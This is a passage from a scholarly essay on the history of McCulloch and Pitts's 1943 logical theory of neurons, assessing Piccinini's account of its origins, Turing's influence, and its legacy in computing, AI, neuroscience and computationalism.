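Abraham gives Pitts a larger share of the idea. She describes him as already fascinated by Leibniz's notion of a machine that reasons, and says the two men wondered together whether the nervous system might be one. Her evidence that Pitts had read Leibniz again comes from Lettvin. Kay's account is closer to Piccinini's. It says that McCulloch had known the logic since the 1920s but could exploit its techniques only with Pitts. *Warren McCulloch's Turn to Cybernetics* (Aizawa, 2012) is also closer to Piccinini's account, and finds that Pitts gave mathematical clarity and rigour to McCulloch's views on psychons and circular causality.

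Pitts's silence about whether the brain was a logical machine is limited evidence of what he thought, because he was writing for Rashevsky's journal on problems Householder had suggested and had little occasion to raise the question. He had also studied logic with Carnap and knew far more of it than McCulloch did. The evidence from 1943 still makes a good case that the logical approach came from McCulloch, but not that the ideas about computation did. In the letters of 1942–43 that Piccinini quotes, McCulloch writes about propositions, inference and *Principia Mathematica*, but never about Turing or computable numbers.

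### How a firing became a proposition

The letters are most informative about the assumption that firings have propositional content. In June 1942, McCulloch explained it in a letter to Frank Fremont-Smith, the medical director of the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation. He wrote that, given the all-or-none law, summation and inhibition, the impulses leaving a part of the nervous system are related to those entering it as logical consequences are to their antecedents. A neuron also supplies its own energy and needs the stimulus only as a trigger, so the size of its response does not depend on the size of the stimulus. McCulloch inferred that a firing is related to its cause as a proposition is to what it proposes. He added that because a neuron responds to only part of the energy reaching the senses, neural behaviour is "not only essentially propositional but abstract".

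The argument proves too much, because McCulloch explicitly applied it to all reactions that draw their energy from metabolism and need only a trigger. The twitch of a muscle fibre is such a reaction, but nobody thinks a twitch asserts that a nerve impulse has arrived.

McCulloch told Lillie in early 1943 that firings correspond one-to-one to psychons, and that psychons have the "property of reference characteristic of propositions". He concluded that one could regard a scientific theory as the natural product of the scientist's neurons. In May he presented the idea to the Illinois Psychiatric Society as half of a solution to the mind–body problem. He said that Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow had just explained purposes by feedback, in which a system uses the difference between its state and its goal to correct itself, and that his own forthcoming work would explain ideas. He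 also said that systems like the nervous system "necessarily" show the behaviour that makes people call something mental.

In the 1943 paper, McCulloch and Pitts used this assumption to draw conclusions about knowledge from facts about wiring. If a neuron fires when either of two inputs has fired, we can't tell from its firing which one did, nor can we tell from an impulse circulating in a loop when it started. They concluded that our knowledge of the world is "incomplete as to space and indefinite as to time", which makes sense only if the firings are what a person knows.

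Piccinini says that the slide from formal to mental properties "will strike most readers as fallacious". McCulloch showed at most that some chains of firings have the same form as some inferences. But form does not even determine which inference a neuron carries out. Someone has to choose whether firing or silence stands for "true", because the physiology does not settle it. If firing stands for "true", a neuron that fires only if both its inputs fired computes "and". If silence stands for "true", the same neuron computes "or", because it is silent whenever at least one input was silent.

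The heat illusion shows that causes alone don't determine what a neuron's firing means, though McCulloch could have argued that they do, since he held that a firing means its adequate stimulus occurred. Either the heat receptor or the cold receptor can set off the heat neuron, so by McCulloch's rule its firing means "heat, or brief cold". That is true when a cold object touches the skin for a moment, yet the person has the illusion of heat. To describe this as a mistake, McCulloch and Pitts had to let the firing mean just "heat", but the rule doesn't justify leaving out "or brief cold". McCulloch came close to the issue when he told Lillie that he had left out the malfunctions of neurons because they belong to "a theory of error", but this illusion can occur without any malfunction.

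Piccinini notes that McCulloch never explicitly stated, let alone solved, the problem of how a mental state comes to have content. In fairness, writers on computational theories of mind began to discuss the problem explicitly only in the late 1960s.

### How much Turing mattered

Abraham calls Turing's breakdown of computation into elementary steps central to the collaboration, and Kay says that Turing's device became McCulloch's model for the brain. Both rely on McCulloch's later statements, most importantly his 1948 remark about treating the brain as a Turing machine. He made it in the discussion of a paper by John von Neumann at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting on brain mechanisms and behaviour at the California Institute of Technology. He also said there that reading Turing had led him in the "right direction".

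This is McCulloch's own testimony, but he was responding to von Neumann's theory of automata, where Turing was the natural comparison. He also left out the tape, as he did in his letter to Schouten that year, so he was not describing the paper accurately. And he said "the important thing" was that they had to take a logic and mark each proposition with the time of its signal, rather than anything about Turing's machines. That fits the letters of 1942–43 better than an account in which the theory was built around Turing machines.

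In 2010 Aizawa published an article disputing the common view that the sciences of mind and brain got their notion of computation from Turing. He argued, among other things, that this notion did not play the role in McCulloch and Pitts's early work that people often attribute to it. Piccinini replied on the Brains blog in the post *Aizawa on Turing-Equivalent Computation and Cognitive Science*. He found the argument persuasive and accepted that Turing machines and computability "probably played only a minor role in McCulloch's thinking" when McCulloch wrote his paper with Pitts. But he thought Aizawa underestimated how much the link between nets and Turing machines mattered afterwards. Aizawa answered that he had no view on that, because he had discussed only what McCulloch wrote between about 1943 and 1953.

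They hardly disagree on this point. In *Did McCulloch and Pitts 1943 Offer a Theory of Cognition*, Piccinini falls back on the claim that the 1943 paper brought digital computation into the theory of cognition, whatever role computation had in the original theory. That claim is about the paper's readers, and it can be true even if the passage on Turing was an afterthought. The concession also leaves the priority claim intact, since McCulloch and Pitts did publish the link first. But the concession makes it harder to say, as Piccinini did in 2004, that they used Turing's notion as an ingredient of their theory.

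Piccinini has not kept consistently to what he granted Aizawa. In his 2022 post *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, he writes that McCulloch and Pitts took up Turing's work and put it "at the core" of their computational theory. He warns at the top of the post that he will sometimes put past views in slightly anachronistic terms, and this may be a case of it. The sentence is defensible as a description of the theory that grew out of the paper, but it conflicts with his concession if it describes what McCulloch and Pitts were doing in 1943.

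Piccinini also suggests that McCulloch and Pitts may have taken the word "circle" in their paper from Turing, who used it for machines that run forever without producing the desired output. The word is weak evidence of Turing's influence, because a loop of neurons is a circle in the ordinary sense, and McCulloch and his colleague at Bellevue had already discussed whether a "vicious circle" caused the tremor of Parkinson's disease.

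The published text proves that at least one of McCulloch and Pitts knew Turing's work by December 1943, and Piccinini is probably right that both did. It does not show whether they read Turing before or after they had the theory, or which of them saw the connection. A dated draft of the paper or a letter by Pitts from those two years might settle these questions, but Piccinini cites neither.

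## How the theory reached computers, AI and neuroscience

The theory's first influential readers were mathematicians, and Pitts took it to some of them in person. In 1943 Jerome Lettvin, then an intern at a Boston hospital, recommended him to Norbert Wiener. Lettvin recalled that Wiener skipped the greetings, led Pitts to a blackboard and started on a theorem, and that Pitts objected after about five minutes. Piccinini tells the story in his dissertation, which covers the theory's early readers up to 1946 in far more detail than the 2004 article does.

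According to Wiener, he and Pitts thought seriously about the connection between brains and computers only after Pitts came to MIT. He wrote in 1945 that this was when Pitts realized how directly relevant the 1943 paper was to the design of computing machines. Wiener was recommending Pitts for a fellowship, so he had a reason to play this up.

### Von Neumann's report on the EDVAC

John von Neumann came to the theory separately. In 1940 the Hungarian physicist Rudolf Ortvay had urged him to study the brain as a network of neurons that signal to each other like automatic telephone exchanges. Von Neumann did not follow this suggestion until he read McCulloch and Pitts's paper, shortly after it came out. In August 1944 he began advising engineers at the University of Pennsylvania who were building an electronic calculator, the ENIAC, and planning a more capable machine, the EDVAC.

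Von Neumann's "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC" (1945) described a computer that keeps its instructions in internal memory along with its data. He compared the machine's arithmetic, control and memory units to the associative neurons of the nervous system, its input to sensory neurons and its output to motor neurons. He also argued that neurons are digital elements, because they are either inactive or excited and respond after a definite delay. Following McCulloch and Pitts, he ignored "the more complicated aspects of neuron functioning". Vacuum tubes can imitate these simplified neurons, so he could design circuits as nets of neurons and leave the electronics for later.

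The idealized neuron also let von Neumann avoid naming specific hardware. According to History of Information, he did this so that the government would not classify the report and so that engineering problems would not distract from the logic.

Von Neumann noticed that the nets were timed more like the computer than like the brain. The computer was to have a common clock, as the nets did, but he wrote that the nervous system is "presumably asynchronous".

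### Shannon's precedent

Piccinini claims that McCulloch and Pitts's technique "inspired the notion of logic design". This is too generous, because the American engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon had already published a method of logic design in 1938, in "A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits". Shannon showed that Boolean algebra, an algebra with only two values, describes circuits made of relays, which are electrically operated switches. Two switches in series pass a current only if both are closed, and two in parallel pass it if at least one is. An engineer can therefore write the behaviour a circuit should have as a formula, simplify the formula and build the simpler circuit. The 2004 article doesn't cite Shannon's paper. The dissertation lists it in the bibliography, but its chapters on 1943–46 mention Shannon only in connection with chess.

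Von Neumann still drew on McCulloch and Pitts. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the only citation in his report is to their 1943 paper. Carleton College's account of his work on computing says he used their "logical symbolism", which seems about right. Their neurons had a threshold and a fixed delay, which Shannon's algebra of open and closed contacts did not build in.

Both are useful for arithmetic. For example, a machine that adds two binary numbers one column per step, starting from the right, can use a single neuron to carry 1s. The neuron needs at least two impulses to fire and has three synapses, one from each number's line and one from its own axon. If at least two of these are active in one column, the neuron fires one step later, in time to add the carried 1 to the next column. When the machine adds 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, both lines fire in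 the first column, so the neuron fires during the second. One line and the neuron are then active, so the neuron fires again during the third, and the sum is 100.

So Shannon was the first to design switching circuits by logic, while McCulloch and Pitts supplied the notation in which von Neumann described a computer. Von Neumann's citation of McCulloch and Pitts is good evidence that he drew on their work. But his report is an unfinished draft with only one reference, so he may also have drawn on Shannon or Turing, neither of whom it cites. The *Communications of the ACM* article discusses the suggestion that von Neumann took the idea of the modern computer from Turing's 1936 paper. In a 1949 letter, von Neumann said that the new general-purpose machines should be, or at least might be, universal in Turing's sense.

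Turing's 1945 design for a computer cites von Neumann's report, and his biographer Andrew Hodges says that Turing was using the report's notation for logical networks in 1946.

### A group that compared brains with computers

In December 1944 Wiener, von Neumann and the computer designer Howard Aiken invited a small group to discuss computing machines, control devices and the nervous system. The group met in Princeton on 6 and 7 January 1945, without Aiken, and McCulloch met von Neumann there for the first time. Von Neumann spoke about computers and Wiener about communication engineering. On the second day, McCulloch and the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó described what was known about the organization of the brain.

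Wiener later dated this meeting to the winter of 1943–44, and most historians repeated the error until Piccinini corrected it from the letters. The theory brought engineers and physiologists together more than a year after its publication, not within weeks as the wrong date suggests, and by then von Neumann was already working on the EDVAC.

The group planned a society, a journal and a research centre, but wartime work and secrecy hindered these plans, and the group seems to have dissolved soon afterwards. Its core members kept in touch. In October 1945 Wiener wrote that he, Pitts and von Neumann agreed that computing machines and the brain are both "in essence switching devices". They thought that the same concepts and mathematics should describe both, but, as Piccinini notes, they were not yet saying that the brain is a computer.

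In March 1946, McCulloch chaired the first of the Macy meetings, a series of interdisciplinary conferences funded by the Macy Foundation. Von Neumann opened it by explaining digital and analog computers. The neurophysiologist Lorente de Nó followed with a talk on neurons as relays in "the computing machine of the nervous system", though the wording comes from a summary McCulloch wrote later. This was the first time the group had compared the nervous system to a computer before a wider audience, and two participants, including the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard, objected to describing it as purely digital.

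### Why physiologists ignored the theory

Lettvin wrote that everyone in neurology and neurobiology ignored the theory, but that it inspired the future enthusiasts of artificial intelligence. Piccinini largely agrees. He suggests that physiologists stayed away because the theory made no testable predictions, explained no observed neural phenomena and was remote from anything they could do in a laboratory. McCulloch and Pitts did not use it directly in their own later experiments. Wiener and von Neumann, who had little training in physiology, liked the claim that the theory had reduced the mind to the brain, and the idea that explaining an inference only requires designing a net that performs it. Most of all, they liked the mathematics, which they hoped to use for building intelligent machines.

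Von Neumann soon had doubts too. In November 1946 he wrote to Wiener that Turing, Pitts and McCulloch had shown "in absolute and hopeless generality" that a neural mechanism can do anything a definite procedure can. He thought this made the brain harder to understand, because if there is a net that can produce each such behaviour, observing the behaviour doesn't reveal which net produces it. He thought only detailed work on cells could help, and he compared the available methods to investigating the ENIAC with a fire hose. He also noted that the nervous system works together with hormones, which are not digital. He proposed studying simpler things, such as viruses and how organisms reproduce themselves.

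McCulloch and Pitts's equivalence theorems protected the theory against objections to its simplified neurons, but they also left experimenters with little to test. This probably explains the physiologists' indifference to the theory better than their unfamiliarity with mathematics does.

Lettvin's verdict needs one qualification, because physiologists did take up a descendant of the theory once it was used to interpret recordings from real nerves. In 1959 Lettvin, McCulloch, Pitts and the biologist Humberto Maturana published a study of the signals in a frog's optic nerve. Piccinini says they interpreted these signals in terms of Pandemonium, a pattern-recognition program by Wiener's former student Oliver Selfridge. Pandemonium owed a lot to a 1947 paper in which McCulloch and Pitts had modelled how the brain recognizes shapes and sounds. Piccinini calls the frog study a breakthrough and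 a model for much later work.

### Symbolic AI and connectionism

Piccinini adopts the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's claim that the 1943 theory is the common origin of two approaches to AI. Classical, or symbolic, AI uses programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Connectionism uses networks of simple units, and these networks usually learn by changing the strengths, or weights, of the connections between units.

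Piccinini's dissertation traces some of the links to AI. On the symbolic side, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two early leaders of the field, said that Selfridge's work first inspired theirs. Piccinini also traces the work of John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky to von Neumann's theory of automata. He calls them von Neumann's students, which is only loosely true, since neither wrote his thesis under von Neumann. On the connectionist side, Piccinini says the 1947 paper led to the first wave of neural network research, whose best-known figure was the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt.

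These links support Boden, but several of them run through the 1947 paper and personal contacts, so they are better evidence for the influence of McCulloch and Pitts's circle than for that of the 1943 theory. Later researchers also dropped much of the theory. Newell and Simon kept rule-governed reasoning but not neurons. Rosenblatt kept threshold units, but his 1958 perceptron learned from examples by adjusting its connections, whereas McCulloch and Pitts had fixed the wiring and replaced learning with loops. He wrote that symbolic logic and Boolean algebra were poorly suited to studying networks with many random connections, and he used probability theory instead. The two approaches also came into conflict despite their common origin. Minsky, who was close to McCulloch's group at MIT for many years, published the best-known critique of perceptrons with Seymour Papert in 1969.

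The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argued in 1996 that Turing had anticipated connectionism independently. In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Turing described "unorganised machines", networks of simple two-input units connected largely at random. In one version, a teacher can train the network by switching connections on and off. Unlike a McCulloch–Pitts neuron, each unit is active unless both its inputs are active, so it is active even when neither input is. This difference and Turing's emphasis on training support Copeland and Proudfoot's claim. But Turing had already worked with von Neumann's neuron notation, so he probably didn't develop his ideas completely independently. The report had little chance to influence Rosenblatt because it remained unpublished until 1968.

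A resemblance between two pieces of work is weak evidence that one influenced the other. In the mid-1940s, Pitts and Wiener studied large, randomly connected nets using statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with very many parts. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield made similar mathematics central to neural networks. Piccinini notes the parallel but knows of little direct historical connection, and Pitts had destroyed his manuscripts. Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton for work on artificial neural networks, and the Swedish academy's scientific background to the prize traces such networks back to McCulloch and Pitts. That is fair for the idea of a network of threshold units, but the learning and the statistics for which the prize was awarded came from other work.

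Theoretical neuroscience also moved away from McCulloch and Pitts's mathematics. After 1943, many researchers went back to the differential and integral equations that Rashevsky had used, and added tools from control theory, statistics and information theory. McCulloch and Pitts had published a short follow-up with Rashevsky's associate Herbert Landahl in 1943, in which they tried to define Rashevsky's excitatory and inhibitory quantities in terms of their nets. According to Piccinini, the main thing today's models retain from the 1943 theory is the description of neural activity as computation.

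### From a thesis about calculation to a thesis about brains

Piccinini thinks this habit rests partly on a mistake about the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns what people can calculate by following a definite procedure. His argument has four steps:

1. Before 1943, computing was one human activity among others, like cooking or walking, and the thesis was about that activity.
2. McCulloch and Pitts described whatever their nets do as computation. If brains are like the nets, all neural activity is computation, and so is every mental process.
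3. The thesis then seemed to state the powers and limits of brains.
4. Later writers forgot that this reading depended on idealized neurons. They took it for a mathematical result and cited the thesis as evidence that brains compute.

Piccinini finds this ironic, because McCulloch and Pitts had simplified neurons precisely so that logic and Turing machines could describe them.

The inference fails because the thesis is only about definite procedures and leaves open which things in the world follow them. A Turing machine can calculate a planet's position next year to any desired accuracy, but that doesn't mean the planet is calculating its orbit.

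In his dissertation, Piccinini examines three ways of filling the gap. One is to claim that Turing machines can compute whatever any physical system does. He argues that this is false for some important classes of system, and that even if it were true, brains would be computers only in the sense that everything is.

The philosopher Judson Webb argued in 1980 that people have only finitely many internal states and can distinguish only finitely many external ones, as Turing had assumed. But Turing's argument was about a person doing a calculation, whose states must correspond to instructions of finite length. That reason for limiting the states doesn't apply to a brain that is doing something else, and neuroscientists routinely use equations that allow infinitely many states.

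Daniel Dennett's argument is better. He reasoned that an explanation of intelligence must not leave an intelligent part unexplained, so it has to end in operations that need no intelligence, and he concluded that these must fall under the Church–Turing thesis. Piccinini accepts this for theories that explain behaviour by procedures. Other theories can meet Dennett's requirement by dividing a system into parts and describing what each part does. Physiologists explain the heart this way, without supposing that its valves follow instructions.

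A computationalist can reply that the case for computation never depended on the thesis. All sciences idealize, as Rashevsky had argued in his own defence. If a computational model of the brain predicts results that its designers did not build into it, the success counts as evidence even though they chose the idealizations to suit the mathematics. This reply is good, but it does not support the 1943 theory, which by Piccinini's account made no testable predictions. The reply also makes computationalism an empirical hypothesis that needs support from neuroscience, which is what Piccinini wants.

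His history of the mistake is less secure than his logic. He shows that people used the thesis in this way after 1943, and von Neumann, who knew the paper well, is a plausible link. For most of the philosophers he lists, such as Dennett and Jerry Fodor, he shows only that they wrote later and made similar claims. They could have misread Turing independently of McCulloch and Pitts.

### Neither digital nor analog

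The 2004 article ends by suggesting that it may be time to reconsider how far current knowledge of neural mechanisms justifies computationalism. Piccinini gave his own answer in "Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition" (2013), written with the biophysicist Sonya Bahar, which defends a weak form of computationalism. Sense organs turn light, sound and pressure alike into trains of impulses, or spikes. Further processing depends on how often and when neurons fire, so the same processing could in principle take place in another medium. Piccinini and Bahar consider this enough to make it computation in a generic sense.

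Piccinini and Bahar deny that neural computation is analog, because analog computation requires continuous signals and spikes are discrete events. They also deny that it is digital. Digital computation works on strings of digits, and in a string it must be definite what counts as a digit and which digit comes next. If a spike is a 1 and silence is a 0, there must be a rule for how long a silence makes one 0 and which spikes in different neurons belong to the same step. McCulloch and Pitts settled both with a common clock, but real neurons have no such clock. Firing rates also vary by degrees, which digits do not. They conclude that neural computation is a distinct kind of computation and needs its own mathematics.

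This argument is weakest in its generic notion of computation, which is broad enough that a critic could ask what is left of the original thesis. Piccinini answers that the notion still excludes most physical processes. Digestion, for example, is excluded because it depends on the chemistry of particular substances, so it could not take place in just any medium.

Piccinini's book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* (2020) develops this position and includes a version of the 2004 article as the chapter "The First Computational Theory of Cognition". The new title replaces "mind and brain" with "cognition" but keeps "first". Piccinini makes a larger change to the theory surrounding the history. He now credits McCulloch and Pitts with introducing a digital account of neural computation that he believes is false.
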